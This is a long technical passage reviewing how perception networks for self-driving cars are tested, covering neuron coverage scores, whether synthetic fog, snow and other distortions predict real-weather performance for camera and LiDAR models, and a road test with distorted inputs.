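A tester who can't try every input or prove the model right on all of them has to decide when to stop testing. Programmers face the same decision, and one measure they use is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run at least once. A statement that no test has run could contain any fault, so a low score is a clear warning that testing is inadequate.

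Statement coverage is useless for a neural network because every image passes through the same operations, so a single image runs nearly all of the code. Researchers have therefore looked for other things to count, inside the network or in the test data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the resulting coverage scores and their uses.

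### Counting active neurons

The oldest of these scores, neuron coverage, dates from 2017 and treats neurons as the counterpart of statements. A neuron is one unit of the network. It adds up weighted inputs and outputs a number, and it counts as covered if that number exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

NC(T, t) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x.

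A detector with two pixels and four neurons shows how the score behaves. As before, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the detector reports a pedestrian when s is positive:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₄ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

s = 0.3 − 0.5h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃ + h₄

All three images below contain a pedestrian.

| Image | Pixels | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
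| A | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.10 |

With t = 0, image A alone gives a coverage of 50%, and A and B together give 100%. The detector is right on both. It misses the pedestrian in image C, but C cannot raise the score, because A has already activated h₁ and B has already activated h₃. C is the first image to activate h₁ and h₃ at once, but neuron coverage doesn't count combinations.

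Full coverage can be almost as easy to reach in real networks. Sun, Huang and colleagues remark in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few inputs from the training data can be enough for 100%. But coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured eight networks on sets of 100 unaltered images, after rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. The average coverage was 86% at t = 0 and 1.2% at t = 0.75. A target such as "90% neuron coverage" therefore means little without a stated t, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

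### Ranges of activation and pairs of neurons

Later scores measure more than whether each neuron has been on once. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest output of every neuron on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. Suppose a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 2 in training and k is 4. Test outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 reach the first and last sections, so the neuron is 50% covered. An output of 2.3 is outside the training range and counts towards neuron boundary coverage, which covers outputs above or below that range. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only outputs above it.

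Reaching 100% is much harder with these scores. DAVE-2, one of the driving networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, has 82,669 neurons, which gives about 83 million sections when k = 1,000. Each image puts a neuron in at most one section, so a test set needs at least 1,000 images to reach 100%.

A more elaborate family borrows from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule in the guidance for the most critical aviation software. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a program that brakes if the camera or the radar reports an obstacle and the car is moving. Four tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations:

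| Test | Camera | Radar | Moving | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the camera, tests 3 and 4 only in the radar, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the car is moving. The decision also differs within each pair.

Sun, Huang and colleagues transfer the idea to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. In the strictest analogue, sign-sign coverage, a pair is covered if both neurons switch on or off between two test inputs while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays in the same state. Layers of 67 and 22 neurons have 89 neurons but 1,474 such pairs. On ten small classifiers of handwritten digits, a program that generated inputs to cover these pairs reached between 87% and 100% of them, and between 6% and 19% of its pairs of test inputs were adversarial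 examples. The program also searched for the smallest change to each image that would achieve coverage, so that search may explain the adversarial examples as much as the coverage target does.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), which left the score out of its experiments, reports that the computation grows with the square of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons. For 100 images and a network the size of DAVE-2, that is on the order of 70 trillion steps.

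Cheng and colleagues have a more basic objection. Each condition in a program describes a situation the programmer had in mind, such as a moving car, but nobody assigns a meaning to a neuron. It is therefore unclear what a tester learns about the road when one neuron switches another on or off.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests, as it should if coverage measures the quality of a test set. They used eight networks with 478 to 563,210 neurons. Four classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), two classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and two predicted steering angles from a public set of road images. They modified two standard adversarial searches by adding a term that rewards even activation across a layer, which generally activates more neurons. By varying the weight of this term,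 they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage.

A "defect" in this study is a perturbed image that the network gets wrong. For the driving networks, an output counted as wrong if it fell in the wrong two-degree interval of a steering range divided into 25. There were 64 correlations between coverage and the share of defects, one for each combination of eight networks, two searches and four thresholds. Only two were strong and positive (0.7 or above), and 33 were negative. Both strong positive correlations came from the same digit classifier under one of the two searches, and under the other search the corresponding correlations were slightly negative. For DAVE-2, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

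They also measured how natural the images looked, using two automatic scores from research on image generators. One of 64 results showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images, while 44 linked higher coverage to less natural ones. The predictions also became less evenly spread across classes. Each set of images for classification began with equal numbers from every class, but some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed images towards those classes. Three of 64 results showed a strong link between higher coverage and more even predictions, while 21 linked higher coverage to less even ones.

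Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. Their numbers seem to support only a weaker claim about defects.

For seven of the eight pairings of search and threshold, the average correlation across the networks lies between −0.08 and 0.10, which suggests no dependable relation rather than a harmful one. The experiment also made the two goals compete, so the average success rate of the searches predictably fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose from 0 to 100,000. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, not a cause, and that their warning is about using coverage as a target for generating tests.

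*Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023) reports a similar result with a different score, which is highest when each neuron's outputs are spread evenly over its range. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 82% of unaltered images. Random noise lowered this to 80%, a search for the small changes that most increased coverage lowered it to 81%, and a standard adversarial search lowered it to 13%. The coverage search therefore found no more errors than random noise did. Training the network for high coverage helped somewhat, raising accuracy under the adversarial search from 13% to 28%, but training on adversarial examples raised it to 71%.

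### Comparing test sets of equal size

Early support for coverage scores came from experiments in which adding adversarial images to a test set raised the score. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that adding any images may have this effect. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, they found that 5,000 ordinary images gave a multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

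Researchers compared image sets of equal size that mixed ordinary and adversarial images in different proportions, using nine pairings of model and dataset. A useful coverage score should rise with the proportion of adversarial images. The correlation between multisection coverage and that proportion was at least 0.4 in one of 29 combinations of model and attack, and negative in 13.

The results for the two driving networks make it especially hard to justify using a coverage score to decide when to stop testing. Chen and colleagues altered road images by blocking out parts of them or changing the light. For their version of DAVE-2, the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of altered images was 0.19 for blocked images and −0.86 for changed light. Test sets with more lighting changes therefore tended to score lower, although most testers would consider them more demanding.

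### Measuring distance from the training data

One score, surprise coverage, did much better in that comparison. It is based on how unusual the network's internal outputs on a test image are compared with those on the training images. In the likelihood-based version, the tester estimates how densely the training outputs fill each region, and an image is surprising if its outputs land in a sparse region. The tester then divides the range of surprise values into sections, and the score is the share of sections that the test set reaches. If the range runs from 0 to 100 in ten sections, images with values of 3, 7, 12 and 55 cover three sections, or 30%.

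For the two driving networks, Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.99 between this score and the share of altered images. But the score depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which the tester has to choose. They had set it to the highest value among all their test inputs. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth, the correlations for a digit classifier fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. (They did not repeat this check on the driving networks.)

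The upper limit is useful because it excludes irrelevant inputs, such as a photograph of an apple given to a traffic-sign classifier, which would have a very high surprise value but be useless as a test. However, an overturned lorry may have an equally high value for a detector whose training data included none, so a limit low enough to exclude the apple could also exclude the lorry. The tester cannot tell the two apart from the surprise value alone.

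Some distribution-based scores have no upper limit, so they can rank two test sets but cannot show that either is complete. One example is NeuraL Coverage, which summarises how much the neurons in a layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NeuraL Coverage does not qualify as a coverage criterion.

Other methods don't use the tested network and instead learn a compact description of the images. Guo and colleagues describe two that train a second network to compress each training image into a short list of numbers, divide the range of each number into sections, and count combinations of sections. Experts therefore don't have to name features. However, the description is learned from the training images, so it may fail to represent an object that never appeared in them. The newer method also filters out inputs that look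 unlike the training data, which removes irrelevant images but could also remove images of rare hazards.

### Coverage of listed scene attributes

Scores based on named attributes are easier to interpret. Projection coverage, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the t-way counting described earlier to a dataset. Experts list conditions and their possible values, and the score is the share of pairs (or triples) of values that the images contain. Experts also give weights to important values, and these are multiplied when values are combined. If rain and night each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of rain at night before that pair counts as fully covered.

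Their worked example has six conditions:

- weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy)
- a straight or curved lane
- one or two lanes
- the lane the car is in
- whether there is a vehicle ahead
- whether there is an oncoming vehicle

These give 69 possible pairs of values, since a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, the program generated six more and reached a pairwise score of 100%. Eleven images can contain at most 11 of the 72 possible full combinations, or 15%.

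As with any t-way test set, the bigger gap is the conditions nobody listed, which here include pedestrians, darkness and fog. A serious list would be far longer than the one in this small demonstration, but Cheng and colleagues describe the experts' criteria as incomplete. *WM-Cov* (2026), which scores simulated driving scenarios, has the same limitation. For each attribute, it divides the number of listed values that the tests reached by the total number listed. An unlisted value adds nothing to the score, even if it appears in a test. *WM-Cov* then averages the results for single attributes and for selected pairs, so a high result for one can partly hide a low result for the other.

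A listed attribute can also cover scenes too different for one image to represent. For example, "Vehicle ahead: yes" describes both a clean white van at ten metres and a muddy trailer at eighty.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies that build these systems, reports that practitioners keep adding recorded and generated scenarios and sort them by driving conditions. None described an established method for deciding when they have enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relays a similar complaint that combinatorial testing offers no systematic way to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

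### Choosing which images to test or label

Coverage can help guide testing even if a score cannot certify a model. Guo and colleagues describe using it as feedback to steer a search towards behaviour that earlier tests have rarely exercised. An adversarial search lacks this feedback and may find the same kind of error repeatedly. The researchers also see coverage as a way to choose which images to label, since a test fleet records far more than people can annotate. A greedy procedure can pick whichever image adds most to the coverage so far.

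With the four-neuron detector, the procedure starts from image A and picks B next because B activates two new neurons. This is a sensible way to avoid near-duplicates, but it leaves image C, the only one the detector gets wrong, until last.

Experiments on this use have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues review a 2022 study that found that ranking images by the model's uncertainty worked better overall than ranking them by coverage. They also review a 2021 study that found that uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with misclassification, and that images chosen for uncertainty improved a retrained model more. But in a 2024 study of errors on ordinary images, a form of surprise coverage outperformed both the neuron-based scores and the uncertainty measures. Measuring distance from the training data therefore seems more promising than counting neurons, although the dependence on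 settings that Chen and colleagues found remains a problem.

In two of the reviewed studies, neuron and multisection coverage rose with the number of different classes in test sets of equal size, most clearly when there were few classes. A low score can therefore reveal a repetitive test set. Attribute coverage is more useful for this purpose because testers can see from an empty cell exactly what to collect next, for example a curved road in the rain.

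Most of this evidence comes from tasks much simpler than finding objects in traffic. MNIST appears in 64 of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed, CIFAR-10 in 48, and the public set of road images for steering in nine. Guo and colleagues list point clouds among the kinds of data that still need suitable coverage criteria, so there is even less basis for relying on these scores to test a LiDAR detector.

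## Whether artificial distortions predict performance under real conditions

A more direct way to justify testing on distorted recordings is to show that models that do well in artificial fog also do well in real fog. Researchers score a group of models on one artificial and one natural test set, then calculate the correlation r between the two sets of scores. If the two scores are plotted against each other, r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. It is near 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other.

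Studies seem to disagree about whether performance under artificial distortions predicts performance under real conditions. The best-known comparison on ordinary photographs found almost no link, while later work on street scenes found a strong one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what they counted as "real conditions".

### Ordinary photographs

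In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included adversarial perturbations and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. The natural conditions used only unmodified images. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, contained new photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure. Another, ObjectNet, showed familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Others contained video frames, or photographs chosen because one network had misclassified them. People had checked the labels, so an ideal classifier would lose very little accuracy on any of these sets.

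The difficulty with comparing raw scores is that a better classifier tends to do better everywhere. Among 78 models that had no special robustness training, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore measured whether a model did better than its standard accuracy would suggest. They called this effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

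Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that is normal for a model with that standard accuracy. It is a straight line fitted to the ordinary models, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

In the paper's illustration, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 70% for the first and 80% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second of −4. The second is still the better choice for someone who only wants the fewest errors, since it is more accurate on both test sets.

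Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness on artificial and natural shifts for the models with robustness training or extra training data. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. Several models that did far better than expected on distorted images did no better than expected on new photographs. Results were similar for the other natural test sets.

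Some models trained on much larger collections did have positive effective robustness, but the best only narrowed the loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and a model trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural performance better than the average over all corruptions did, but training a model on them did not make it much more robust to new datasets.

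Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images as training data, gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two datasets of neighbouring video frames. Such frames are perhaps the closest natural counterpart to a small perturbation, because they look almost the same to a person but can still change a classifier's answer. However, the adversarially trained models had lost so much general accuracy that, among models with the same basic design (ResNet-50), they did worse on the difficult frames than models without the training, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. Adversarial training succeeded most clearly on drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions of objects, where one model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

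None of the seven natural test sets in the main comparison was a weather test, so the study is weak evidence about fog on a road. It is better evidence about unfamiliar scenes, which distorting old recordings cannot produce.

### The choice of distortions

A benchmark might also predict poorly because it contains the wrong mixture of distortions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with 40 corruptions. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training a network on either one made it more robust to the other. Grouping the corruptions by overlap produced six categories. Five were clearly spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth was mixed.

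They then assembled thousands of random benchmarks from these categories. For each one, they measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost and correlated those losses with the losses on five natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories represented | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
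| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

The balance between categories of corruption also mattered. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmarks so that some categories dominated, the average fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. The existing benchmarks ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, which were not balanced across categories, averaged 0.702 and 0.650. Three of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur, so a driving benchmark that copies the list gives almost half its weight to two closely related families.

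A better selection of distortions improved predictions modestly, but not in every case. The two existing benchmarks predicted performance on ImageNetV2 better than the balanced ones did, with correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 compared with 0.785.

Those figures are much higher than the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between corruptions and the same natural test set. One likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues correlated raw accuracy losses without subtracting what a model's standard accuracy would predict. They report checking that the standard accuracies were comparable, but their classifiers ranged from a small network to a very large one trained on extra images, so general quality may still account for part of the correlation.

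### Street scenes in real weather

For driving, the most useful natural test set is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. It contains real, annotated street images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The scenes are similar to those in Cityscapes, an older dataset recorded in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. A researcher can therefore train a model on Cityscapes, distort the Cityscapes test images, and compare the model's results on them with its results on ACDC.

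*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of corruption for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to that class by the number that either assigned to it, then averages the results over all classes.

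They used 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor, from older convolutional networks to recent transformers. Each was trained on Cityscapes and tested on the fifteen standard corruptions at severity level 3. The correlation between the average score on the corruptions and the score on ACDC was 0.759. The score on whichever corruption hurt a model most was a slightly better predictor than the average. Results for individual conditions varied widely:

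| Artificial distortion | Real condition | r |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall correlation is good evidence that artificial corruptions can help to rank segmentation models, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that these corruptions are a reliable substitute for real conditions. Their further conclusion, that researchers need not capture images of real conditions, goes too far, because artificial fog and changes in brightness were poor guides to real fog and real darkness, two of the four conditions in the dataset.

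Oddly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The frost distortion lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, which may disturb a network in a similar way to real fog. It seems that a distortion can be a useful test without looking like the condition it predicts, and that one named after the condition may be a poor test. The standard fog corruption, like the haze formula in *DeepCert*, ignores how far away each object is. Changing an image's brightness likewise doesn't add the headlights, street lamps and deep shadows of a road at night.

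The correlations are also imprecise. If we treat the 26 combinations as independent, the usual 95% intervals are about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Many of the networks share a design, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Images from a generator

Newer image generators can produce more convincing weather than a fixed distortion can. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Loiseau, Vu and colleagues adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to Cityscapes without using any images from ACDC. They gave it the map of labelled pixels for a Cityscapes scene and a text prompt containing a word such as "snow" or "night", and it produced a new image with roughly the same layout in those conditions.

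They tested 40 segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on both the generated and the real images. They also included the correlation between a model's score on ordinary Cityscapes images and its score in the real condition, a baseline that Agnihotri and colleagues' analysis lacks.

| Real condition | r with ordinary images | r with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 |
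| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Roads in India | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The generated images added a great deal of information for night and snow but none for fog. Their correlation for fog was 0.77, which is high but no better than the baseline. On Indian roads, where the layout and vehicles change as well as the light, they predicted performance slightly less well than the ordinary test set did. The India result resembles what Taori and colleagues found for new photographs. However, a larger version of the generator raised the correlation to 0.93 for India and 0.89 for fog.

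Loiseau and colleagues also tried a physics-based fog simulator, which reached 0.82. This suggests that the weak result for fog in the 2025 comparison came from the simple fog corruption rather than from any special difficulty with fog, although the two groups of models differed. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation.

The method still depends on seed inputs, because each generated scene takes its layout from an existing Cityscapes scene. It can put snow on a familiar street, but the main weather test does not add a fallen load or an unusual junction. (Loiseau and colleagues inserted unknown objects in a separate experiment and again found a strong correlation with a real test set.)

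### The gap for object detectors

Most of this evidence comes from models that label pixels, while a planner usually works with a list of objects. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group as Agnihotri's study, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It tests segmentation in real weather but detection only under artificial corruptions, so it cannot show whether the correlation holds for detectors.

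Its results give a further reason to doubt that adversarial tests predict performance in bad weather. An adversarial search that could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 made nearly all the segmentation models fail completely, so their scores differed too little to test for a correlation. Among the detectors, performance under corruption was strongly related to accuracy on undistorted images but had no clear relation to performance under adversarial perturbation.

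Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, another driving dataset, and tested them in real weather on ACDC without further training. The largest loss was at night, at 62.9% of the clear-weather score. DETR, the only transformer-based detector, kept the lowest share of its clear-weather score, averaging 69% across the four conditions. In the segmentation benchmark, by contrast, transformers had generally been more robust.

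The clear test images came from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, so the change of dataset may account for part of each loss, though Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses entirely to the conditions. They also did not run the detectors on artificial versions of the same conditions, which would have shown whether that cheaper test gave the same ranking.

Test sets of real bad weather are often small. The fog images in this experiment contain 2,134 cars but only 23 buses. An older set, Foggy Driving, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). A weak correlation for a rare object type may therefore be due to chance in the real test set as much as to a fault in the artificial one.

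### Training LiDAR detectors on simulated snow

LiDAR researchers have mostly studied a related question, whether training on simulated weather helps a detector in real weather. This indirectly tests how realistic the simulation is. If simulated snow had the same effects as real snow, a detector trained on simulated snow should perform about as well in real snow as one trained on real snow, all else being equal.

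Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, used a physical model to add snow to clear point clouds from KITTI, a German driving dataset, and a learned model to adjust the strength of the returns. They trained PV-RCNN detectors on 4,000 frames of various kinds and tested each version on real snow from CADC, a Canadian dataset. The scores are average precision in percent, with a strict threshold for box overlap.

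| Training frames | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| Half clear, half real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
| Half simulated, half real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| Real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

For cars, simulated snow closed slightly more than half the gap between training on clear data and training on real snow. It also helped alongside real data, where replacing the clear half of a mixed training set with simulated snow added about seven points. A second experiment, starting from clear nuScenes data, showed a similar pattern.

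It is hard to judge how much of the remaining gap is due to unrealistic snow, because the detector trained on real snow also had training data with the same sensor, roads and annotation style as the test data. CADC's LiDAR has 32 beams and KITTI's has 64, so a detector trained on KITTI would probably perform poorly on CADC even in dry weather.

Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha (2026), in *WILD SAM*, avoided most of this problem by using one dataset recorded in several seasons. The detector Voxel-RCNN, trained on summer data, had an average precision for cars of 69.0% in summer, 21.0% in real snow and 16.5% in real rain. Adding simulated snow to its training data raised its mean score over cars, pedestrians and bicycles in real snow from 24.3% to 32.0%. Most of the gain came from pedestrians. The score for cars rose only to 23.9%, far below the summer figure.

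The corresponding experiment for rain used a different detector, PV-RCNN++. Simulated rain lowered its mean score in real rain from 21.4% to 20.2%. The simulator therefore helped in snow and did slight harm in rain, although the change of detector makes the two results harder to compare. The stated intensity of the simulated snow made little difference, with rates of 5, 10 and 20 millimetres per hour leading to mean scores of 32.0%, 32.5% and 30.6% in real snow.

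### What simulated LiDAR weather gets wrong

One known fault is the strength of the simulated returns, which detectors use along with the position of each point. In a companion paper, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Anand and colleagues used a physical model to add snow to point clouds from computer-generated streets and found that the distribution of return strengths was far from that in real snow. They then trained a second network on real snow recordings to correct the values.

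A detector trained on 2,000 frames of real snow scored 29.6% for cars. Adding 2,000 frames of physically simulated snow raised this only to 30.4%, but adding frames with corrected return strengths raised it to 37.7%. Without real training frames, the correction made little difference (4.1% and 6.0%). Those low scores may be partly due to the artificial streets, so they do not measure only the realism of the snow. The paper's rain experiments used simulated rain for both training and testing, so they are not evidence about real rain. *WeatherGen* (2025) similarly found that point clouds from a learned generator resembled real snow data more closely than simulated ones did.

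Learning a correction from real snow requires recordings of real snow. A tester who simulates a condition because no recordings of it exist therefore cannot train a correction this way.

Simulators also leave out conditions that accompany falling snow. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five LiDAR detectors on real winter recordings from Michigan, sorted by how many of the points were snowflakes. All five had been trained on clear-weather KITTI data. Average precision rose with heavier snow, whereas simulation studies typically find that detection gets steadily worse. A second test on CADC, after further training on that dataset, showed the same trend less smoothly.

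Detectors scored higher in heavier snow in the Michigan data because the cars in those frames had more LiDAR points on them. When Yang and Bos filtered out the snowflakes, scores improved by 6.7% on average and the upward trend remained. Across all five detectors, the number of points on a car and its distance were the main influences on whether it was detected, while snowfall intensity had almost no effect.

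Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car increases its surface area and scatters the laser light in all directions, whereas bare paint can reflect much of it away from the sensor. They have not yet confirmed this explanation, and the heavy-snow frames may differ in other ways, such as where they were recorded. Either way, simulators that only add snow to the air would miss the effect, because the cars in their point clouds remain bare.

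Heavy snow may still be unsafe for a LiDAR, but a simulated severity level changes one factor, while real weather changes several together, sometimes in opposite directions. A simulation can therefore correctly show that snowflakes in the air harm detection and still wrongly predict how a detector will perform on a snowy day.

These LiDAR experiments mostly compare ways of training a detector. None of them tests the same group of detectors on both simulated and real weather, so they provide no LiDAR correlations comparable to those from ACDC.

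### Ranking models and predicting their errors

Even a perfect correlation would not make an artificial test a substitute for a real one. Suppose four detectors look for pedestrians in synthetic fog and in real fog, with these results:

| Detector | Found in synthetic fog | Found in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 40% |
| D | 75% | 50% |

Each detector's score in real fog is twice its score in synthetic fog minus 100, so the points lie exactly on a line and r is 1. A tester who uses the synthetic results to choose a detector will correctly choose D. But D misses a quarter of the pedestrians in synthetic fog and half of them in real fog. If the company approves any detector that finds at least 70% of pedestrians in synthetic fog, it will approve C and D, which find 40% and 50% in real fog.

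In this example, every detector misses exactly twice as many pedestrians in real fog as in synthetic fog. A tester who knew that factor could correct the synthetic scores, but measuring it requires tests in real fog. The factor also depends on the severity level, since milder synthetic fog would raise all four synthetic scores and leave the real ones unchanged. Agnihotri and colleagues chose level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, not to match any particular density of fog.

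*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts the severity levels of its artificial rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range found in real rain and snow. The paper acknowledges that this checks only the images' appearance and does not test whether the models' rankings carry over to natural weather.

The real results also show that ranking models correctly doesn't establish that they are safe. Loiseau and colleagues give night scores for seven of their models, each the most robust of its type on ordinary images. The generated images ranked these models fairly well, but the models' mIoU on real night images ranged from only 12% to 40%. If the real scores of all 40 models were spread as widely as these seven, a line fitted to real data with a correlation of 0.85 would still typically mispredict a model's score by about six points.

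The distinction between raw scores and effective robustness explains much of the disagreement between the studies of photographs and those of street scenes. If every model lost 10 points in synthetic fog and 30 in real fog, the raw scores would correlate perfectly, but every model would have an effective robustness of zero, and the synthetic test would add no information to the scores on clear images. A buyer choosing between models can reasonably use raw scores, since it doesn't matter to them why a model is better. A developer who wants to know whether training on distorted images has made a model more robust needs to allow for its accuracy on clear images.

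How well artificial distortions predict real performance also depends on the type of shift. Artificial snow and real snow share at least some physical effects, and the correlations for snow are high. Distortions share no such effects with a new country or an unfamiliar arrangement of objects. For those changes, distorted images provide poor evidence, and the quality of evidence from generated images depends heavily on the generator.

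The high correlations were also calculated across very different models. In the night test, the four older convolutional networks scored between 12% and 17%, and the three transformers between 31% and 40%. Any test that separates those two groups will produce a high correlation, even if it ranks the models within each group badly. A developer is more likely to compare two versions of one network that differ by a point or two, and a correlation across 40 different designs is little help in choosing between them.

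Finally, these studies predict mIoU, which is not the most important measure for pedestrian safety. A person 50 metres away fills a small part of the image, so a segmentation model can miss that person entirely and lose almost nothing in mIoU, provided it labels the larger, nearer pedestrians correctly.

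## What happens when distorted inputs drive a real car

A test on recorded data measures a model's errors but not how a vehicle would react to them. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may not matter if the detector finds the same person a fifth of a second later, but even a slight steering error may be serious if it lasts through a bend. Measuring these effects requires a vehicle that drives using the distorted inputs, and most researchers have done this in simulators. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues did it on a public street, in a Volkswagen Passat that drove itself while an onboard computer distorted its camera images or LiDAR point clouds as they arrived.

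### Two driving systems on one street

The camera system is a small neural network, based on the DAVE-2 design, that turns each frame directly into a steering command. It has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the researchers trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives. The LiDAR system, Autoware Mini, has separate modules for perception, planning and control. It removes the ground from the point cloud, groups nearby points, draws a box around each group and plans a path around the boxes. The grouping follows a fixed geometric rule, so the LiDAR results come from a conventional algorithm, not a learned perception model.

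The street is 450 metres long and has three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the right-hand lane. It has no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The car drove at 20 km/h throughout.

Lambertenghi and colleagues first applied all 72 distortions to recorded data. (They report the camera results out of 42, although their catalogue lists 41.) They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers to see which distortions ran fast enough for live driving. The limit was 33 milliseconds for a camera frame and 200 milliseconds for a point cloud. Five camera distortions and 11 LiDAR distortions were too slow, and one snow simulation took an average of 36 seconds per point cloud. The road tests still included simplified versions of LiDAR snow, rain and fog, but not the camera's fog and rain distortions, which had no simpler version.

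That left 36 camera and 20 LiDAR distortions for the road tests. The researchers started each one at its highest severity level and moved to a lower level only if the car failed. They counted a run as a failure if the car steered too erratically to set off, turned too little or too much in a bend, left the road or collided with an obstacle. They did 119 runs, about one for each combination of distortion and severity level they tried.

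### Offline error and failures on the road

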